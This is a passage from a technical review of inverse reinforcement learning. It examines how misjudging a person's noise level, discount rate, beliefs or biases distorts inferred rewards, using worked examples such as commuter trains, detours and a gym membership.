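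Making β depend only on the question also failed, with 9.4% unbiased answers on BRU, because all labels for a question then share the same β. With three biased labels and one unbiased label, the best-fitting reward is log(3)/β higher for the biased answer, so lowering β widens the gap. If β is instead 0.95 for the unbiased label and 0.05 for each biased one, the unbiased answer scores about 2.6 points higher.

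At that gap, however, the formula gives the unbiased answer a 92% chance of being chosen and the biased one a 47% chance. These add up to 139%, so they can't describe how anyone chooses. A β that depends on which answer the person chose is a weight reflecting the judge's opinion of that answer, not a noise level in a model of the person.

The method therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, results for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy all improved by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1, while results for the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy improved by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge's scores, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse them where they were backwards, and chose θ and k using data with known unbiased answers. They report that the adjustments still did more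 good than harm when they added noise to the judge's scores, but for this test they only recalculated β and didn't retrain the models.

Someone must therefore know, at least roughly, which answers are biased. Probability theory can settle that for some questions. For example, two things can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is, even if most people say otherwise. But one annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, and no outside standard shows which score was the mistake. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is weakest for matters of taste and value, where the person's own choices may be the only evidence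 of what they want.

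## When does a better human model guarantee a better reward?

A human model can be wrong about more than the noise level. Researchers would like a guarantee that, whatever the kind of error, the inferred reward gets closer to the real one as the model gets closer to real behaviour. Hong and colleagues proved a guarantee of this sort, but it holds on average over the data that the person would really produce, not for every possible dataset.

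### How curvature limits the error

Let θ\* be the person's true reward parameters and θ̂ the ones the learner infers. The main assumption is strong concavity, which means that the log-probability of the observed actions, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Hong and colleagues then prove (their Theorem 3) that

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D,

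where D is the average KL divergence between what the person does and what the learner's model predicts for someone who wants θ\*. The average runs over the states the person visits. The model may therefore be badly wrong about people with other wants, or about situations that never come up.

With plenty of data the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to the person's actions.

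1. The learner picks the θ̂ at which L is highest. Since L curves downwards by at least c, moving from θ̂ to θ\* must lower it by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖².
2. The same drop, L(θ̂) − L(θ\*), equals the model's divergence from the person at θ\* minus its divergence from the person at θ̂.
3. A divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most the divergence at θ\*, which is D. Combining this with step 1 gives the theorem.

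In other words, a wrong reward can improve the fit by at most D, and with enough curvature only nearby rewards fit that well. (The last step of the published proof drops a term as if it were a KL divergence. It isn't one, because the data come from a person with reward θ\*, not θ̂. With ample data the argument above avoids the problem, and it needs concavity only in the learner's own model.)

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and lowering that bound doesn't always reduce the error itself. Suppose three trains save 0, 1 and 2 minutes. A commuter who doesn't care about time but often overlooks the middle train takes them on 45%, 10% and 45% of mornings. A Boltzmann model predicts that someone indifferent to time would take each train on a third of mornings, so the divergence between the commuter's choices and the model's prediction is 0.15. The model still infers the correct weight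 of zero for time, because the commuter saves one minute on average, the same as someone choosing at random.

A second model allows for the overlooked train but wrongly assumes a slight bias towards the fastest one. For an indifferent commuter it predicts 42%, 10% and 48%, a divergence of only 0.002. Because the fastest train is no more popular than the slowest, the inferred weight under this model is −0.07 per minute saved, a mild dislike of saving time. The error rose from 0 to 0.07 even though its upper bound fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.07.

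### Near-certain choices weaken the bound

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on c. In a Boltzmann choice with β = 1 between two options, where one has an extra unit of a feature with weight θ and is chosen with probability p, the curvature of the log-probability is p(1 − p). This is the same quantity that made near-certain choices so sensitive to small errors. Because c must hold for every θ the learner considers, the most one-sided choice in that range determines it.

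| Most one-sided choice in the range | Largest possible c | 2/c | Error allowed when D = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 77% | 0.177 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 22 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 202 | 0.45 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 2,002 | 1.4 |

If θ can be arbitrarily large, p(1 − p) has no positive lower bound and the theorem doesn't apply. The learner must rule out very strong preferences in advance, as in the earlier compactness argument.

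The bound can be useful when the range of θ is sensible. Suppose θ lies between 1 and 4 and its true value is 3. The model then predicts that the person takes the better option 95% of the time, and 2/c is about 113. The error can't exceed 2 within this range, so the bound is informative only while it is below 2. It reaches 2 when the person actually takes the better option about 89% of the time. The learner would then infer θ = 2.06, an error of 0.94, which is a little under half the bound.

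The theorem bounds the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only 29%. But when the shift in choice probabilities is small, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that shift, so halving the shift roughly halves the bound on the error.

### Planning can break the assumption

For a single choice, the Boltzmann log-likelihood is concave whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features. It may not be concave when the person has to plan. Hong and colleagues give one counterexample, and a commuter's choice of route provides another. Suppose the direct train and the route through the junction are equally good, except that the junction also offers a scenic onward train worth θ more than the ordinary one.

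If θ is positive, going through the junction is worth θ more than going direct. If θ is negative, the commuter plans to take the ordinary train, so the two routes are worth the same no matter how bad the scenery is. With β = 1, the slope of the log-probability of heading for the junction is therefore zero for every negative θ and jumps to one half at θ = 0. The slope of a concave function never increases, so this function isn't concave for any c. Concavity fails because Q∗ is calculated assuming that the person will take the best option later, which makes it a maximum of several straight lines, and such a maximum bends upwards.

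Under the maximal causal entropy model, the log-likelihood is always concave in the reward weights, which is why Ziebart and colleagues' fitting problem is convex. Averaged over whole journeys, the log-likelihood is the person's feature totals times the weights, minus the highest reward plus entropy bonus that any policy could earn under those weights. It still isn't strongly concave if some change to the weights leaves behaviour the same.

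### Plugging in a specific bias

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two familiar mistakes. Corollary 4 covers people who have false beliefs about the transition probabilities, and Corollary 5 covers people who discount the future more steeply than the learner assumes (myopia). Both corollaries use the size of the bias to bound the policy divergence, and therefore the reward error.

A simplified version for a Boltzmann person with β = 1 shows what such bounds can promise. (Its constants may differ from the published ones.) Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the person assigns to any outcome of a step. One such error changes the value of an action by at most δ times the range of future values, and the errors build up over later steps. In total, no action's value is off by more than

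γ R_max δ / (1 − γ)².

If each value is off by at most v, each log-probability is off by at most 2v, so D ≤ 2v and the squared reward error is at most 4v/c.

In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used to test the corollaries, the person had five actions and a discount rate of 0.98, and the unknown reward parameter was 3, in a range from 1 to 4. With R_max = 3, v can be as large as 7,350δ. The squared error can't exceed 4 anyway, so with c = 1 the bound is informative only if the person's beliefs are accurate to within about one part in 7,000. A sharper inequality, D ≤ v²/2, relaxes this to one part in 3,700. If γ were 0.5, even the cruder bound would be informative for errors of up to 17 percentage points.

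Myopia gives a similar result. Here v is at most R_max times the difference between 1/(1 − γ) at the discount rate the learner assumes and at the person's actual rate. Even when these rates are 0.98 and 0.9798, the upper bound on the squared error is 5.9, more than the largest error possible.

These bounds are loose because they allow for the worst case at each step. For example, an impatient person undervalues nearly every action, often by similar amounts, but Boltzmann choices depend only on the differences between the actions' values. The bounds also treat c as fixed, which limits the rewards they cover. For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount rate or the dynamics is small enough to be safe.

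### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Simulations can show how large the errors are when nobody designs them to be bad. In three gridworlds, Hong and colleagues had the learner infer a single reward value from simulated people with biases of varying strength. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They gave the learner every part of the reward except the pad's location. Some simulated demonstrators acted on a wrong model of how the craft moved, and others were agents whose training had stopped partway.

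The reward error tended to shrink along with the policy divergence, as the theorem predicts. The biases were ordinary ones, such as impatience, and none acted like the adversarial spikes. This is good evidence that the adversarial case is unusual, though it doesn't show how often real biases cause serious errors in the inferred reward.

Ten people then played Lunar Lander. A person's policy can't be observed directly, so Hong and colleagues estimated it by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict a player's action from the situation. As they moved the learner's assumed model towards the cloned model in steps, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

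That experiment tests one series of improvements, which ends at a model fitted to the players themselves. In practice, researchers don't know what the correct human model is, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to offset it, as with the overlooked train. Building the cloned model also required demonstrations with known pad positions, whereas nobody has demonstrations labelled with a person's true values.

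The inferred reward in these experiments can be wrong in only a few ways. When only one number is unknown, a bias can only make the estimate too high or too low. In the gridworld setup above, every allowed value is positive, so the learner cannot conclude that the person wants to avoid the thing they are seeking. Inferring the pad's position is also easier than inferring a trade-off, because a player who wobbles on the way down still ends up near the pad.

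When the reward has several parameters, a bias can also shift inferred weight from one feature to another, as it did for the earlier person who was careful about only one of two features. An experiment with one parameter can't produce this error, but it can test whether the estimate of that parameter gets gradually worse as the human model does. In these tasks, the estimate did get gradually worse.

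### The dispute over the assumptions

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this analysis. It measures reward error by parameter distance, which is a poor guide to how two rewards rank policies. It assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. It also relies on strong log-concavity, which they call "rather opaque" and largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues accept these limitations but do not settle whether typical problems satisfy the concavity condition.

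The second and third objections are closely related. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum, so if two rewards tie for the best fit, c can't be positive. Potential shaping always creates such ties when the learner may assign any reward to any step. The theorem therefore never applies to an unrestricted Boltzmann or maximal causal entropy learner. It can apply to a learner limited to a few reward features, if no combination of them amounts to potential shaping or S′-redistribution.

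The objection to parameter distance is weaker when the learner knows that the person's preferences are reasonably strong. Suppose the inferred reward is a distance e from the true one, and the part of the true reward that affects how policies rank has length m, with m greater than e. The sine of the angle between the two standardised rewards is then at most e/m, and the STARC distance is at most about 0.7 × e/m. An error of 0.2 against a length of 2 gives a STARC distance of at most about 0.05. If the length is less than 0.2, the same error could completely reverse the ranking of policies.

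A small parameter error is reassuring only if the person's preferences have some minimum strength. Hong and colleagues also need a limit on how one-sided choices can get, which in a simple choice means a maximum preference strength. Without such limits, the negative theorems of Skalse and Abate apply. The two sets of results are consistent, but they leave a practical disagreement about whether anyone can justify the limits for a real person.

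### Guarantees that use local curvature

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) relaxes the requirement of strong concavity everywhere. It covers entropy-maximising models whose reward is a weighted sum of features, and it measures error in the weights using the local curvature. Errors in directions that strongly affect behaviour count heavily, while those in directions that leave behaviour unchanged don't count at all. Measured this way, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, and in the simplest setting no method can do much better.

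These guarantees hold even if the human model is wrong, but they then describe how quickly the estimate approaches the best-fitting reward under that model. Bounding the gap between that reward and the person's own requires a separate argument.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which the person demonstrates, so that the inferred reward will also work elsewhere. It ignores directions with no curvature, such as those produced by potential shaping. It starts with a warm-up phase that gathers enough data to bring the estimate near the right answer, after which only the curvature near that answer matters.

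Its result for imperfect experts assumes that some nearby reward explains the person's behaviour in every environment on offer. The person might be slightly mistaken about the goal, for instance. Let ε_mis be the most that this person loses, in any of those environments, compared with someone who pursued the true reward as well as the model allows. The machine's own loss is then at most, up to constant factors,

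the usual statistical error + ε_mis.

Only the first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The machine will eventually do about as well as the person, apart from those constant factors, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to do better. That is a limitation for anyone who hopes a machine will learn what people want and then pursue it more competently than they do.

A wrong noise level fits this framework because it only rescales the reward. If the person's real level is k times the assumed one, ε_mis is at most (k − 1)² times a constant that depends on the environment, so the bound for a 10% error is a quarter of the bound for a 20% error. The wrong scale reduces performance only because performance here includes the bonus for random choice, and a machine with the wrong scale balances reward and randomness incorrectly.

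The "nearby" condition is strict. The proof requires the distance between the two rewards to be at most 1/R, where R = η B H(H + 1), η is the assumed noise level, B is the largest size of a feature list and H is the number of steps. The distance counts only the directions that behaviour can reveal. If η and B are 1 and the true weights have length 1, then R is 2 for a single choice, and the noise level can be off by as much as 50%. For a task with ten steps, R is 110, and the noise level must be within about 1% of the truth. Beyond these limits the error may well stay small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

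The assumption has the same form as Skalse and Abate's exact condition, except that here one slightly different reward must explain the person's behavior in all the environments at once. Someone who overlooks options or occasionally loses attention will usually not meet that condition. The paper's analysis also covers only small environments with finitely many states, and only rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

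A learner can also add curvature artificially. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that infers rewards from comparisons but can't observe the full state of the environment and has to estimate it from an imperfect model. It adds a penalty of strength ζ to the fitting problem to ensure that the likelihood curves enough. An error of size ε in the estimated state then contributes a term proportional to ε/√ζ to the error bound, and the penalty itself contributes one proportional to √ζ. Making ζ proportional to ε balances the two terms, and both shrink like √ε. To halve this part of the bound, the learner has to estimate the state four times as accurately. The error here is in the learner's model of the environment, not its noise model, but the trade-off is the same. Adding curvature makes the reward estimate less sensitive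 to errors but also pulls it away from the best fit to the data.

### People who are still learning

All of these guarantees assume that the demonstrator's policy is fixed. Even the half-trained lunar lander pilots had stopped improving by the time they gave demonstrations. Real people often get better at a task as they demonstrate it, and a learner that mistakes their early errors for preferences has the wrong kind of model.

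Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator that started out ignorant and updated its estimates of each action's value after every attempt. The task was a five-by-five gridworld with 25 possible reward functions, so the prior probability of the right one was 4%. After 181 attempts, a learner that assumed the demonstrator followed a fixed Boltzmann policy had barely improved on that 4%. The early attempts misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

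A roughly correct model of learning was much better. A number λ from 0 to 1 describes how much a learning rule relies on the rewards that eventually arrive rather than on the person's current estimates. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, the inferred probability of the true reward was at least 20% for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8. That is still far from certainty, but in this case knowing that the person was learning mattered more than knowing exactly how they learned.

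Giles and Chan also found that a beginner can reveal more than an expert. Suppose that pressing either of two buttons yields an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent and presses them equally often, so an observer can't learn which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

A person has low regret if the average reward they miss out on per step shrinks towards zero. Assuming only this avoids having to model how the person learns, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that it isn't enough to guarantee an accurate inferred reward. Someone who always chooses the first of several options has no regret if that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, and also none if all the options are worth the same. The choices are the same in both cases, so any inferred reward will be wrong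 by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the person is observed.

When a person has low regret, their choices reveal the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that always predicts that the person's latest choice is the best one accumulates at most one unit more regret than the person. That is enough to copy someone's favourite choice in a familiar setting. To rank the other actions, the learner has to see the person choose inferior options, and choose the worst ones less often.

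Boltzmann choice has this property. The same paper proves that counting choices works for a person whose estimates converge to the true rewards and who makes Boltzmann choices based on those estimates. If the person's cumulative error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the learner's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error tends to zero. The proof assumes that β is known and that every option keeps a reasonable share of the choices.

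The bound has the share of the rarest option in its denominator, so near-certain choices are a problem here too. Suppose there are two options, β = 1, and a person who has finished learning picks the worse option 10% of the time. The options' values, centred on zero, are then 1.1 and −1.1. For 95% confidence over 10,000 choices, the sampling-error part of the bound is still 1.04 at the end, almost as large as the values. If the person had been fully trained from the start, the standard error of the estimate would be only about 0.02.

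## What if the person's time horizon or beliefs are misjudged?

Besides a noise level, a learner needs the person's discount rate and their beliefs about where each action leads, and it usually has to assume both. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and Skalse and Abate point out that it is often hard to infer the rate from a given policy.

A wrong noise level is often harmless because it only rescales the reward. But Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 (Theorem 3.7) that if the discount rate or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The theorem covers errors in the discount rate for every human model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, and errors in the transition probabilities for every model whose predictions don't change under S′-redistribution.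 All three standard models meet both conditions.

That theorem counts any change in the best policies as a failure, however slight. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that however small the mismatch in the discount rate (Theorem 4) or the transition probabilities (Theorem 5), the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. A STARC distance of 0.5 is the distance between a real preference and complete indifference. They had earlier guessed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. Theorem 4 requires only an environment in which some choice affects what happens next.

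### A detour at two discount rates

Skalse and Abate explain Theorem 4 with an example that has three states. A person can go straight from the first state to the last, or take a detour through the middle one. Suppose going direct earns a reward of 1, while the detour earns 0 on its first step and 1 on its second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9, so going direct is better.

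Now add 0.9x to the detour's first step and take x from its second. This is potential shaping, and at a rate of 0.9 the two changes cancel for any x. At 0.8 they don't, and the detour is worth

0.9x + 0.8 × (1 − x) = 0.8 + 0.1x,

which beats going direct once x exceeds 2. Suppose x is 3, so that the detour earns 2.7 and then −2. A person who discounts at 0.8 prefers the detour by 0.1 points. A learner that assumes 0.9 infers that the detour is 0.1 points better at 0.9, where the true reward makes it 0.1 points worse. There is only one decision to make, so the STARC distance at 0.9 is 1.

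A smaller mismatch needs a more extreme reward to cause the same reversal:

| Person's real discount rate | x must exceed | Detour's rewards at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.8, then −1 |
| 0.89 | 11 | 9.9, then −10 |
| 0.899 | 101 | 90.9, then −100 |

Theorem 4 allows every possible reward function, including the one in the last row, so reducing the mismatch never makes the learner safe. Anyone who is sure that no single step could be worth −100 to the person can rule out that row.

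### Where the 0.5 comes from

The general proof involves three discount rates: the one the learner assumes, the one the person uses, and the one used to compare the inferred reward with the true one. The first two differ, so the third must differ from at least one of them.

Suppose the discount rate used to compare rewards differs from the person's. Then some reward R† is potential shaping at the person's rate but still ranks policies at the comparison rate. Because potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, the person behaves identically whether they want R† or −R†, and the learner must infer the same reward in both cases. R† and −R† are 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them. If the comparison rate instead differs from the learner's, the learner's model predicts the same behaviour for some R† and −R†, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

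For a Boltzmann learner, the error can get arbitrarily close to 1. Skalse and Abate don't state this, but it follows from their construction. Suppose the comparison rate is the learner's. Because the Boltzmann model can produce any policy that gives every action some probability, some reward R₀ makes the person behave exactly as the learner would expect of someone who wants −R†. Adding a huge multiple of R† to R₀ doesn't change the behaviour, so the learner still infers −R†, even though the true reward is now almost entirely R† at the comparison rate.

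### Is impatience a mistake?

Comparing the rewards at 0.9 treats the person's extra impatience as an error. If the impatience is part of what they want, the detour with x = 3 is the better route for them, and a machine that plans at 0.9 with the inferred reward will take it, because the two wrong assumptions cancel. They generally cancel with a Boltzmann learner, which reproduces the differences in value between the person's actions. As long as the machine plans at the rate the learner assumed, in the environment where the learner observed the person, its best policy is the one the person would choose without noise.

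The cancellation fails if somebody later corrects the discount rate without inferring the reward again. The learner might have explained the person's choices with a reward of 1 for going direct and, for the detour, a reward of 0 followed by 1.22 one step later. At the assumed rate of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.1, more than going direct, as the choices suggest. At the correct rate of 0.8, it is worth 0.98, so the corrected machine goes direct even though the person prefers the detour.

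### A slippery floor

For Theorem 5, Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap around, so that walking off one side leads back in on the other. On a dry floor, each move goes where the person intends. On a slippery floor, a move to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. The following two rewards have the property that their example needs:

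| Where the step ends up | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. A person who believes the floor is slippery therefore behaves the same way under either reward. On a dry floor, A rewards going right and B rewards going left, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

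Here too, a smaller mismatch requires more extreme rewards. If the person thinks the floor makes them slip only 1% of the time, a diagonal step to the right has to earn 199 under reward B to make up for the −1 on straight steps.

The problem can remain even if rewards depend only on the state and the action, so that straight and diagonal steps must earn the same. With such rewards, as Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper, potential shaping has to use the average potential of the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities. A change to the rewards that cancels out under the person's beliefs can therefore still alter the ranking of policies under the true probabilities.

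### Reconciling this with the linear bounds

Hong and colleagues proved that false beliefs and short-sightedness cause limited errors, with bounds that shrink as the bias does. The detour example contains both results. Moving from one discount rate to another changes the detour's value by

(difference in rates) × (reward on the second step).

This is linear in the mismatch. Theorem 4 holds because nothing limits the size of the second factor.

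Suppose the learner knows that going direct earns 1 and that the detour's first step earns 0, and must infer only the reward θ on the detour's second step. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the person's is 0.8, it infers 0.8θ/0.9, which is 11% too small. If the person's is 0.899, the error is 0.1%. At a discount factor of 0.9, the inferred reward favors the wrong route only if θ lies between 1.11 and 1.25 in the first case, or between 1.111 and 1.112 in the second. Potential shaping can't add to these errors because it would have to change the first step's reward, which the learner has fixed at 0.

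The positive result assumes that one reward in a chosen family fits the data best and that the family contains the true reward. If the family is wrong, the error may not be detectable from the data. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.899, for whom the detour earns 91.8 and then −101, values it at 1.001. The learner with a single unknown fits this value exactly with θ = 1.112 and infers that the detour is slightly better at a discount factor of 0.9, where its true value is 0.9.

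Hong and colleagues' assumption suits an engineer who knows what the reward depends on and needs to estimate only a few numbers, such as the position of a landing pad or how a driver trades speed against comfort. It is much less suitable when the learner has to discover what a stranger cares about and represents the reward with a flexible function, such as a neural network. A compromise is to require robustness only for a set of likely rewards, which Skalse and Abate suggest could be the simple ones. A simple reward function would be unlikely to contain a reward of 91.8 followed by one of −101 that almost cancels it.

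They also say that the problem disappears for a person who cares about just one transition, because the discount rate then has no effect on which policies are best. This is true when every action has a certain outcome, but not in general. Suppose a sure route to the rewarded transition takes eight steps longer than a shortcut that works half the time. At a discount rate of 0.95, the sure route is better, because 0.95⁸ is about 0.66, which is more than 0.5. At 0.9 it is worse, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43.

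Limits on the reward can offer less reassurance when delays are long. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 and 13% with 0.98. A mismatch of 0.01 therefore changes its weight almost threefold, without any extreme numbers. Decisions about saving, studying or smoking involve long delays, and a person's actual values matter a good deal in them.

### People who don't discount at a constant rate

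So far both the person and the learner have discounted exponentially, at a constant rate per step. Hyperbolic discounting seems to describe people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how this affects reward inference.

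Their example is a gym. Buying a membership earns −1, exercising earns −16, enjoying the benefits one step later earns 30, and going home earns 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. For any other kind, a human model has to specify how the person deals with them:

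| Type of person | How they plan | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keep to the plan made at the start | Buy a membership and exercise |
| Naïve | Plan afresh at each step, expecting to follow through | Buy a membership and go home |
| Sophisticated | Plan afresh, but foresee the change of mind | Go home without buying |

A learner that assumed optimal choice with exponential discounting would badly misjudge the naïve person's rewards. If it knew that going home earns 0, it would have to conclude that buying a membership is at worst neutral and that exercise isn't worth doing for its benefits. But with the true rewards and a constant discount rate of 0.9, exercising beats going home by 11 points.

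Skalse and Abate prove that even when the learner has the right discount function, the inferred reward is too ambiguous to use with a different one. In nearly every environment where episodes have a fixed maximum length, every reward has a second reward that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under a constant discount rate γ. The only exception their theorem allows is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is 0.5 for k = 1.

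Even with three states, two reward functions can produce the same choice under hyperbolic discounting but different best routes under exponential discounting. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1 and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. A detour that gives 0 and then 3 is worth 1.5 to them, and so is one that gives 2.5 and then −2, so they would take either detour over the direct route. With exponential discounting at 0.9 per step, the first detour is worth 2.7 and the second 0.7, so only the first is better than going direct. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what people want from their impulsive behaviour and then help them pursue it consistently. Consistency requires exponential discounting, but the behaviour doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify the best route under it.

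The theorem addresses ambiguity when the human model is correct, and Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrong discount function to future work. But in the three-state environment, only the weight on the next step matters, so a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 is indistinguishable from an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5. Theorem 4 therefore applies to a learner that assumes 0.9, and the mismatch is large.

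### Allowing for the wrong dynamics

A learner may also have the wrong transition probabilities because the person demonstrated the task somewhere else, for instance in a car that handles differently. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a maximum causal entropy learner that tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. Compared with a learner whose expert used the same environment, it loses at most

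γ × (largest reward) × d / (1 − γ)²

in true reward. Here d is the largest mismatch for any action, found by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of outcome probabilities. The bound assumes that rewards depend only on the state.

This linear bound is compatible with Theorem 5 because it limits the loss from the learner's policy, not the error in the inferred reward, and it grows with the largest reward. The bound is also loose for patient agents. At γ = 0.99, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another is enough to make it uninformative.

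Their example shows how the loss arises. An expert heads for a good state, worth 1 on every later step, but slips into a bad state, worth −1, 10% of the time. The learner's environment has no slipping. To match the expert's record it must enter the bad state on purpose 10% of the time, as if the expert's accidents were intentional. At γ = 0.9 this costs 1.8 points out of 9. (Viano and colleagues present the example as evidence that their bound is tight. The bound here is 18, so the example shows only that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.)

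One remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. In the example, an opponent with a 10% chance of control accounts for all the accidents, and the learner heads for the good state every time. In five simulated grid environments, the standard learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust learner stayed closer to the best possible performance. The robust learner did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. These comparisons used the opponent strength that performed best, but in practice someone has to choose the strength. An opponent that is too weak brings back the linear loss, and one that is too strong makes the learner somewhat overcautious.

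The expert in Viano and colleagues' work acts in a different environment from the learner's and understands it correctly, whereas a person with false beliefs misunderstands the environment they are in. The states that person visits still follow the environment's true transition probabilities, and a learner that matches those visits will reproduce the person's mistakes.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) allows for false beliefs by inferring what a person believes about the dynamics from their behaviour. But beliefs are hard to tell apart from wants. The commuter described earlier, who took the connecting train on 46% of mornings, might dread missing the connection or might overestimate how often it fails. It would help to watch the same commuter choose when the stakes are known, such as a fixed payment for arriving by nine, because any odd choices would then have to come from noise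 or beliefs.

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, the mistaken beliefs belong to the learner, which infers rewards from comparisons and has to estimate hidden states step by step. Each step adds some error. The errors stay bounded over time if the environment forgets its past quickly enough. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap whatever the current state is, and κ_Φ does the same for what the learner observes. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P has to exceed 0.6. A train timetable or an ordinary grid, where the next state depends heavily on the current one, fails this test.

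When the condition holds, the bound on the reward error has two parts, one of which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The other part comes from the wrong dynamics, and extra comparisons don't directly reduce it. Shrinking that part requires a better model of the environment, and the paper gives conditions under which more recorded sequences of actions and observations provide one. Like the bounds of Hong and colleagues, this guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a cap on the size of the weights. It also assumes that people's comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula. Even then, near-certain choices make the bound very loose. For sequences of ten steps, with features and weights of length at most 1, the bound contains a factor of about 485 million.

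## What happens when systematic biases are treated as noise?

The theorems about misjudged patience and beliefs allow for any reward function, including one that gives 91.8 and then −101. They don't show how an everyday bias affects a learner choosing from a short list of sensible rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this with simulated people who had eight kinds of bias and a learner that treated them all as merely noisy.

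### Eight ways to plan badly

A planner can work out the value V(s) of each state by starting with a guess and repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)).

The maximum is over actions a and the sum is over next states s′. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this procedure.

| Bias | Part changed | How the person plans |
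|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | Averages over actions, giving better ones more weight |
| Illusion of control | P | Treats the likeliest outcome as nearly certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | P | Exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | R | Plays down large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | The sum of R and γV | Cares about the most intense moment, not the total |
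| Myopic discounting | γ | Uses a lower discount rate |
| Myopic value iteration | The number of updates | Looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discounting | Discounts steeply at first and gently later |

(The person in the first row isn't quite the standard Boltzmann one, because they allow for their own future errors when they plan.)

The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states each had a reward with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule.

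Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it finally gave the true reward. A learner that is certain of the true reward scores 0. A learner that ignores the person and gives all 64 rewards equal probability scores log 64, about 4.16.

### Worse than learning nothing

The learner then assumed that everybody was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This mistake harmed inference far more than switching from one bias to another did when the learner knew which bias the person had. Chan and colleagues found that the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior, which on the random problems means a log loss above 4.16.

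Treating a systematic bias as noise can lead a learner to infer the wrong rewards. In one example, a five-by-five grid of ice has holes in it and two cells with rewards worth between 0 and 4. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead. The reward at the top of the grid is farther away than that, so the person heads for the one at the bottom, whatever the top one is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person would be unlikely to do this if the bottom reward were much smaller, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it isn't.

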